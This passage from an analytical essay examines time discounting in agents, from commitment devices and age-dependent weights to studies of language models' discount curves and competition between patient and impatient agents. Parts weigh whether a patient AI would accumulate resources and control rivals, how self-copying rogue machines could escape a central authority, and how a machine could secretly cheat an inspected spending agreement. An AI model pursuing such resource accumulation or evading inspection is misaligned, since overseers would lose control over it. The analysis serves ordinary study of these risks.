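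The problem also arises outside toy examples. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, model a series of governments that each decide how much a country saves and can't bind their successors. They find that any level of capital within a continuous range can be the long-run result of an equilibrium. How much a government saves depends on what it expects later governments to do, and nothing in the model makes all the governments expect the same thing.

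*Rational procrastination*, an essay about a professor who keeps putting off a phone call, raises a further difficulty for agents that predict themselves. In its example, the professor's later self will probably do whatever he is inclined to do now, which makes the other option look better. If he is inclined to call, his later self will probably call too, so he may as well wait. If he is inclined to wait, his later self will probably wait as well, so he had better call now.

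According to the essay, the professor's difficulty depends on his decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, and here it gives no stable answer. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is a sign of, so the professor compares always calling with never calling, and he calls. A causal reasoner does worse with a job that takes several days, such as a book review. He never starts it, because starting is pointless if his later self won't work on it, and if his later self will, he can leave the work until then.

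### What committing in advance would add

In the gym example, a way to commit itself to exercising is worth up to 1 unit to the sophisticated agent, because it would otherwise stay at home, which is 1 unit worse. The naive agent would gain 2 units, since it would otherwise waste the membership, but it already expects to exercise and so sees no reason to pay for a commitment. The agents that most need a commitment may therefore be the least likely to buy one.

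*Rational procrastination* suggests that the professor make a bet with a colleague that he will make the call by four o'clock. The same method works for the machine with κ = 1. Suppose it agrees to pay 1.5 units on day 10 if it hasn't done the repair on day 9. On day 9, doing the repair costs 1, while missing the deadline has a discounted cost of 1.04 (0.75 for the payment plus 0.29 for the best later plan), so the machine does the repair.

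A commitment holds the machine to the preferences it has when it commits. On day 0, the machine prefers doing the repair in nine or ten days to doing it today, so it would commit to the delay. Someone who wanted the repair done immediately would still have to change how the machine discounts or raise the penalty for waiting.

### Weights that depend on age

A designer can get the effect of a commitment without a bet by basing the weights on the agent's age instead of the length of the delay. Suppose the machine gives a fixed weight of 1/(1 + t) to whatever happens at age t. It starts with the same weights as the hyperbolic machine, so it makes the same plan, to do the repair on day 9 or 10. But the relative weights of the remaining days never change, so it does the repair as planned.

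*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) studies weights of the form k^(−α), where k is the agent's age in steps and α is above 1, so that the sum is finite. It defines the agent's effective horizon as the span that holds half of the remaining weight. With α = 2, this span is about equal to the agent's age, so an agent aged 1,000 looks about 1,000 steps ahead. By a formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), nine-tenths of the remaining weight lies within a span nine times the agent's age. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 has half its remaining weight within about 14 steps at every age.

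Hutter likes these weights because they don't require choosing a fixed time scale, and he remarks that people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead. The weights can also arise from uncertainty about danger. Suppose a machine doesn't know its yearly hazard rate and starts with an exponential distribution over it that has a mean of 10%. Its chance of surviving t years is then 1/(1 + 0.1t), which has the hyperbolic form. At first it gives half weight to a payoff ten years away. If it survives 90 years, it concludes that it is probably safer than it thought, and gives half weight to a payoff 100 years away. Becoming more patient doesn't make it abandon a plan, because it expected this change if it survived.

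Whether such an agent becomes more likely to defer as it ages depends on why it defers. It becomes less likely to put off a cost. If the machine with weights 1/(1 + t) needs another repair at age 50, waiting a day multiplies the weighted cost by 1.1 × 51/52, or about 1.08, so it does the repair at once.

The agent becomes more willing to wait for a better payoff as it ages. Suppose an opportunity pays 1/2 if the agent takes it immediately, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. With α = 2, an agent that meets the opportunity at age 10 waits 1 step, one aged 1,000 waits 21 steps, and one aged 100,000 waits 222 steps. The waits get longer but become a smaller fraction of the agent's age. If payoffs grow at a steady percentage, they eventually grow faster than these weights shrink, whatever the agent's age or the growth rate, so the agent has no best time to stop investing. If a machine's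 resources grow with the cube of its age, as they might if it spread through space, α has to be above 3 to prevent endless waiting.

The same patience makes an older agent more careful. In the earlier example, a process gives a machine an extra tonne of clips now but loses it ten tonnes in fifteen years. With α = 2 and steps of a year, the machine uses the process until it is about seven years old, then stops. A designer could avoid the reckless early years by starting the machine's clock at 100, but that number would be an arbitrary time scale of the kind Hutter wanted to avoid.

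Lamont and colleagues also simulated an agent with age-dependent weights, using α = 1.01. It took the small reward for about 100 steps, then chose the large one more and more often, and ended with 15,412 units. They attribute the shift to the agent's growing horizon. But by the formula, the large reward is worth about 164 even at the first step, compared with about 10 for six small ones. So the slow start probably came from the search method or the program rather than the weights.

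### How language models trade sooner against later

Researchers can estimate a language model's discount function from its answers, even though designers don't choose one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) plotted how much less each model valued a reward at longer delays, then fitted exponential and hyperbolic functions to each model's curve. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbolic function fitted closely and the exponential one fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

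The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of the curve isn't enough to show this, since a hyperbolic discounter with a large κ gives very little weight even to next week. The researchers also left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so the trend applies only to the models they kept.

Later work suggests that this exclusion matters. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one (around $25, $55 or $85) later. A model that discounts in any ordinary way should choose the later sum more often when the premium is bigger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason step by step before answering, didn't show this pattern.

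Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard 27-question test that estimates κ from choices about money. People score about 0.013 a day on average, so a sum loses half its value to them after 77 days. The language models scored below 0.005, so a sum would take more than 200 days to lose half its value to them.

These rates predict behaviour poorly even for people. At κ = 0.013, a person should prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 today and should do the repair at once. Yet many people take the $100, and many put off repairs. If a test of money choices misses so much human procrastination, a low score is weak evidence that a language model won't procrastinate.

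A model's answers may also imitate people's. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* includes an exchange in which a user asked a model how it chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a slightly smaller sum sooner. The model replied that it had no preferences or use for money, and had estimated where people usually switch between the two options, citing research on hyperbolic discounting. Models' explanations of their own answers are not always accurate, but this one is plausible. If it is right, a hyperbolic curve may show only that a model has learned how people answer such questions.

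Even sincere answers given on a single day can't show that an agent will abandon its plans. An agent whose weights depend on its age and one that is unsure how long it will survive can both give the same answers today as a hyperbolic discounter, but neither will reverse its preferences later. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer the same choice again when the earlier date arrived. For an AI working on a long task, they could record the agent's plan at each step and compare it with what the agent did next, as Lamont and colleagues did in their simulation.

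Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its behaviour generally reveals too little about its goal for an observer to work out what an exponential discounter with the same goal would do. In the gym example, the sophisticated agent wants to be fit but goes home without buying a membership, just as an agent that cares nothing for fitness would.

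## A rival that discounts the future less

Whatever discount a designer builds into an agent, someone else can build an agent that discounts less. The fear that the more patient agent would win in the end rests on this argument:

1. An agent that discounts the future more spends more of its resources now.
2. The resources of an agent that discounts less therefore grow faster, until it has nearly everything.
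3. An agent that has nearly everything can control the others.
4. So any agent that discounts will eventually come under the control of one that discounts less.

If the argument works, it also counts against a finite lifespan, since an agent that ignores everything after a set date discounts that part of the future completely.

### How fast the shares diverge

In the growth model, an agent with logarithmic utility (θ = 1) spends a share of its resources each year equal to its discount rate ρ. If resources grow at the rate g before spending, an agent that starts with k₀ therefore has

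k₀ × e^((g − ρ)t)

after t years. Suppose two agents start with 1,000 tonnes each and discount at 5% and 1% a year. After 100 years, the patient agent has e⁴, or about 55, times as much as the other. It holds 98% of the total and the impatient agent holds 2%. The growth rate cancels out of the ratio, so the shares would be the same at any rate of growth.

The growth rate does affect how many tonnes the 2% amounts to. The impatient agent ends the century with 135 tonnes if growth is 3%, with the 1,000 it started with if growth is 5%, and with 148,000 if growth is 10%. With no growth, it has only 7 tonnes left, but it has turned the other 993 into what it values. The patient agent then holds most of what remains, but it has used only 632 tonnes and so has achieved less.

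| Discount rates | Years until the patient agent has 3 times as much | Years until it has 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 27 | 58 |
| 2% and 1% | 110 | 230 |
| 1.1% and 1% | 1,100 | 2,300 |

A small difference in patience takes a very long time to matter, and the less patient agent can cancel it by earning a slightly higher return. If the agent that discounts at 1.1% earns a tenth of a percentage point more on its investments, the two stay level forever.

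Different goals can also lead the agent that discounts more to spend less. With growth of 5%, the machine that counts clips spends nothing even if it discounts at 3%, while an agent with θ = 2 that doesn't discount spends 2.5% of its wealth a year. After a century, the machine has 12 times as much as the other agent.

### Thrift and wealth

In his 1928 paper on saving, Ramsey similarly suggested that if people discount the future at different rates, society will end up with a thrifty class that enjoys bliss and an improvident class at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households earn wages, can't borrow against future wages, and get a lower return on capital as the economy accumulates more of it. The most patient households keep saving until the return has fallen to their own discount rate. If that rate is 1%, a household that discounts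 at 5% finds the return too low to justify saving, so it spends all its savings and lives on its wages.

Becker's impatient households lose their capital but keep earning wages, because someone still wants their work. An impatient machine whose work nobody wanted would have no income once its capital was gone. Wages also stop protecting an impatient household if it can borrow against them, because it will spend them early. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, notes that consumption as well as wealth can end up entirely with the most patient people in models of this kind. Interest rates fall as patient people lend to impatient ones and own a growing share of the market.

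*Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) models an economy that runs on exhaustible resources. Ownership matters in this model because, when the resources are privately owned, the discount factor of the most patient agents determines the whole economy's long-run growth rate.

A patient agent may still fail to survive if its beliefs about the world are wrong. Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that discount factors and beliefs alone decide which consumers survive and which dwindle to nothing in economies where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Markets meet this condition if they are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on any future event.

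Beliefs can outweigh patience. Suppose our two agents also bet on a fair coin each year. The impatient agent knows that the coin is fair, but the patient one thinks that heads has a 70% chance. With logarithmic utility, each divides its savings between heads and tails according to its beliefs. Heads multiplies the ratio of the patient agent's resources to its rival's by 0.7/0.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.3/0.5. One head and one tail together reduce the ratio to 84% of its earlier value. The patient agent's higher saving rate raises the ratio by only about 8% over the same two years, so after a century it typically has less than 1% of the total.

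Among equally patient agents, the market favours those who learn from evidence and who initially gave the truth some chance. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley add that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient. These results assume complete markets. In incomplete markets, an impatient trader with false beliefs can sometimes survive indefinitely.

### Patience at the bargaining table

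A patient agent can also gain an advantage before it has grown any richer. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a prize. If one rejects an offer, it makes its own offer in the next round, and each discounts the prize for every round of delay. Suppose the impatient agent has a discount factor of 0.95 and the patient one 0.99. Let x be the share that the impatient agent keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that the patient agent keeps when it does. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

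1 − x = 0.99y and 1 − y = 0.95x

which gives x = 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. If the patient agent makes the first offer, the impatient one gets 16%. Two agents with a factor of 0.95 would split the prize almost evenly, with 51% for whichever spoke first.

Faster bargaining doesn't help the impatient agent. If each round takes an hour instead of a year, both agents lose much less by waiting, but the impatient one still loses about five times as much as the other, so its share settles at one sixth.

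The model exaggerates how much patience helps in general. Neither agent can have the prize without a deal, so the impatient agent still gains from one. It would do better if it could get more elsewhere, or if it could make a single offer and walk away if refused. An agent that can credibly make such an offer will take nearly the whole prize, however impatient it is.

### What the richer agent can do

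Suppose the patient agent ends up with 98% of everything. To control its rival, it needs to be able to overcome the rival's defences and have a reason to do so. Seizing the other 2% would increase its own resources by about 2%, so a war that destroyed 3% of them wouldn't be worthwhile. It had much more to gain from seizing its rival's share at the start, when the two were equal, but its patience had not yet given it any advantage.

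A less patient rival gets weaker every year relative to a patient agent, so the patient agent has a reason to fight later or not at all. It also has a lot to lose from a war if it expects to win by saving. The comment about the immortal AI depends on the assumption that its competitors will never be easier to beat than they are now, which may be true of competitors that grow as fast as the AI does.

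Losing this contest may also matter very little to the impatient agent. Judged by its own discount rate, copying its rival's plan of spending 1% a year would be as bad as losing 55% of its resources at the start. If its rival took nine-tenths of its resources in year 100, that would be only as bad as losing 1.5% of them today. For the patient agent, the same loss in year 100 would be as bad as losing 57% today. (Losing everything would be infinitely bad for both, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even the impatient agent would go to great lengths to keep a little.)

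The people who rely on the impatient agent are in a worse position. Suppose a town puts a machine that discounts at 5% in charge of its forest. To the machine, a tonne of timber a century from now is worth less than 7 kg of timber today, so it will sell that tonne for 10 kg. A buyer that discounts at 1% values the tonne at 368 kg. Both gain by their own standards, and neither uses force. But a century later, the buyer owns timber that would have belonged to the townspeople.

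Secure property rights therefore protect the impatient machine but not the town, and they make the sale binding. The town would do better to keep ownership of the forest and let the machine sell only the timber it cuts each year.

Limits on growth can also stop the shares from diverging if each agent has territory that it can't sell. Suppose resources in each territory grow at 5% a year at first and more slowly as they approach a ceiling. Each agent builds up its stock until the yearly growth from one more tonne, as a percentage of that tonne, falls to the agent's discount rate. An agent that discounts at 4% settles at 10% of its ceiling and one that discounts at 1% settles at 40%, so the patient agent ends up with four times as much and the ratio stops rising. If they can sell territory, the patient agent has reason to buy the other out, as in Becker's economy.

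Whether greater wealth is a threat also depends on what the two agents want. Trammell studies funders who care about the same public good, so each benefits from it no matter who pays. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything at first while the patient one only invests, and later the patient one takes over all the spending. Suppose each begins with 1,000 units and has logarithmic utility, and the impatient funder discounts at 5% a year and the patient one at 1%. On its own, the impatient funder would start by spending 50 a year and never run out. With a patient partner, it starts at 72 a year and has spent everything after about 24 years.

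The impatient funder can do this because it moves first. Once its money is gone, the patient funder has to pay for the later years or leave the cause unfunded. If both had to fix their plans at the same time, the impatient funder would make its money last about 36 years. The patient funder ends up with all the remaining resources in either case, even though the impatient funder has exploited its concern for the future. Two paperclip machines that both valued clips no matter who made them would be in the same situation.

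### Races in which haste wins

Saving is worthwhile only if the saver still owns its savings later. The fishing company with a discount factor of 0.99 left its fish to breed because waiting a year made them worth about 1% more to it. If there is more than about a 1% chance that another boat will take the fish first, the company should catch them now. A patient company in an open bay therefore fishes as greedily as an impatient one, because otherwise the impatient one gets the fish.

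In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Hanson applies this to settling space. He imagines colonists who send out ships from star to star. No one can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so it goes to whoever lands first. Settlers who travel slightly faster pull ahead and leave descendants at the frontier, so eventually the settlers there are those who move as fast as they can sustain. To do this, they put their resources into ships. On average, only one of the ships launched from each frontier system survives to found a new colony.

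These colonists discount anything that falls behind the frontier, but have what Hanson calls "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with it. In a steadily moving wave, each colony builds up its resources and sends out ships only when local growth has begun to slow. Agents succeed in this model by investing as long as it helps them stay ahead, which an agent with a low discount rate would choose to do anyway.

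Participants in an online discussion of Hanson's model asked whether such racers would beat settlers who want to fill the universe with happy lives. These settlers could race just as hard and start on their final goal only when no more galaxies were within reach. They would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end, which might slow their ships by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, that would put them a hundredth of a light year behind. If space were endless, even this handicap would eventually decide the race, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work, but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. It also means putting off the final goal for billions of years.

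Selection needs many generations to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so competition has many chances to favour the fastest. If settlers instead fly directly to distant galaxies, there are only a few generations, and settlers who keep some resources for other purposes may survive.

### Does competition favour patience?

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicts that if competition continues, it will eventually be dominated by nations, firms or other groups that care about the distant future and can plan for it. Animals plan for part of a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and organisations now plan a few years ahead. He welcomes this trend as a "race to the top", because such groups would take more care to avoid human extinction, and each would benefit from taking a longer view without coordinating with the others.

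The obvious objection is that patient savers have had centuries to take over and have not done so. According to *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, an organisation that wants a growing share of the world's resources must keep its values and spend a smaller percentage of its wealth each year than the gap between its investment return and economic growth. With a return of 5% and growth of 3%, an organisation that spends 1% of its wealth a year increases its share by 1% a year. Starting from a millionth of the world's wealth, it would take about 920 years to reach 1%.

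Few organisations last that long. A critic of Hanson's cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and other organisations die within a century, which amounts to a hazard rate of about 4.6% a year. That is far more than the 1% by which our organisation's share grows. The critic also noted that very few of the Islamic world's many perpetual charities survived or saw their endowments grow.

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson considers three explanations for this puzzle. The first is that genes still shape how people value the future. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so evolution may have led people to discount by about a factor of two per generation, or 2.8% a year if a generation is 25 years. The second is that people are bad at making long-term plans. He leans toward the third, that cultures have been slow to find people and institutions they can trust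 to hold assets and carry out such plans. A reader objected that ageing explains most discounting better than genes do, because people have little reason to save for a self who will be old.

These obstacles may not apply to a machine, which could make exact copies of itself, might not age, and could check whether a copy still had its values. So the failure of human savers to take over is only weak evidence that patient machines would fail too.

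Competition might also favour machines that don't care about the future at all. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun imagines a civilisation of machines whose original task is to make paperclips. One machine puts slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into clips, and another saves metal by making smaller clips. Unless a central authority enforces the original goal, the machines that copy themselves most effectively take over, and making clips becomes a habit that slowly dies out. Even a central authority might tolerate some rogue machines if removing them used more resources than leaving them alone.

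In the growth model, patience helps an agent compete only because it makes the agent spend less on what it wants. An agent that discounts at 1% spends 1% of its resources a year, so an agent that spends nothing outgrows it. If the two start equal, the one that spends nothing has 73% of their combined resources after 100 years and over 99% after 500. An agent needs no final goal or opinion about the future to do this, and one that wants nothing has less to spend on.

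People also dispute whether training would produce long-term goals even without such competition. In an online debate about a machine that would rather have one clip now than a hundred a minute later, one participant thought such a machine was possible but very unnatural. They argued that working out how to affect the world takes the same kind of thinking whether the effects are near or far, and that nobody knows how to train a machine to think about the long term without also making it care about the long term. The other side replied that a machine's intelligence and its goals are largely independent. Neither side offered experiments. The grid-world agents that Farquhar and colleagues trained to look one step ahead did stay short-sighted, but they were too simple to settle the matter.

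Looking further ahead doesn't always win, either. *Against long term thinking* describes a program that plays kalah, a board game in which players capture seeds, by looking eight moves ahead on each turn. It scores a few points along the way and gains control of the board as a by-product. By the time the end of the game is within eight moves, it can collect most of the remaining seeds. The essay concludes that a planner should look as far as the point where the players settle who has control, and not much further. If competing AIs settled who had control within a few decades, a machine preparing for the next thousand years might lose to one preparing for the next thirty.

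### Designers who undercut each other

So far the discount rates have been fixed, but designers choose them. Suppose two designers each build a paperclip machine with 1,000 tonnes of resources and growth of 5% a year, and each fears the other's machine. If one chooses a discount rate of 2%, the other can get ahead by choosing 1%, and the first can respond with 0.5%.

| Yearly discount rate | Tonnes of clips made in 100 years | Resources after 100 years | Share against a rival at 1% |
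|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 2% | 12,700 | 20,100 | 27% |
| 1% | 13,400 | 54,600 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 9,900 | 90,000 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 2,700 | 134,300 | 71% |
| Spends nothing | 0 | 148,400 | 73% |

The first cuts to the discount rate raise output because the machines had been investing too little for a project of this length. Below about 1%, each further cut reduces the number of clips made and gains only a bigger share. If both designers keep cutting, they end up with machines that spend nothing and so make no clips, though each still has half the total, as it did when both discounted at 5%. Competition has brought back the problem that the designers introduced discounting to prevent, which is that the machines put off the final goal for ever.

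Bargaining creates the same temptation. If a machine has a discount factor of 0.95 and its rival has one of 0.99, the machine's designer can raise its factor to 0.99 and get it about half the prize. Raising it to 0.999 gets the machine 91% if it makes the first offer. This advantage lasts until the rival's designer does the same.

Two programs playing rock-paper-scissors can get stuck in a similar way if each can read the other's code. Each can try to predict its opponent's move by simulating the opponent, including the opponent's simulation of it. The program that simulates one level deeper wins. If both have unlimited computing power and neither will stop simulating before the other does, neither ever makes a move.

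Designers would have reason to set the discount rate to zero only if any lead by a rival were dangerous. Suppose a machine can defend itself against a rival with up to ten times its resources. Suppose also that growth lasts 350 years, after which each machine can live off the renewable resources in its own territory. A machine that spends up to about 0.66% of its resources a year then stays within the safe ratio, even against a rival that spends nothing. So the claim that any discounting leaves an agent vulnerable is too strong. How much an agent can safely spend depends on how strong its defences are and how long growth lasts.

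### Agreed limits

Designers could also agree to stop undercutting each other. An agreement about discount rates would be hard to check, since nobody can confidently read a machine's discount rate from its code, but they could agree on a minimum share of resources that each machine must turn into clips every year. If the minimum were 2%, no machine could get ahead by saving more than the rest, and both machines in the table would make 12,700 tonnes.

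A machine that cheated on such an agreement would gain an advantage slowly. If it secretly spent nothing while its rival spent 2%, it would have 22% more than its rival after ten years, and would need 115 years to have ten times as much. Inspectors who visited every few years would have plenty of time to notice, so the agreement would be easier to enforce than a ban on a weapon that could win a war in a week. But the inspectors would need to know what counts as spending. A machine could make its quota of clips, store them in a warehouse and later melt them down to make presses.

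The most patient agents would also have the strongest reason to refuse. Charities already face a version of this dispute. By 2020, donor-advised funds, accounts where Americans set money aside for later giving, held almost $150 billion. In June 2021, two US senators introduced a bill that would force these funds to pay out faster. Trammell argues that holding money back can be a reasonable response when other donors spend too fast. If impatient donors control nearly all the money for a cause, a minimum spending rule would be almost as bad for a patient donor as having its whole budget confiscated. Donors differ in how patient they are. Of 377 people in the effective altruism movement who answered a survey question about discounting, 44% said they did not discount the future for its own sake, and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more.

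An agreement also has to include everyone who could become a serious rival. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that how our descendants behave as they spread into space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Coordination in nature is only local. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but the groups compete for whatever is scarce. Designers who wanted limits to hold in space would have to build them into the first ships before launch, because inspectors sent later could not catch ships already travelling near the speed of light.
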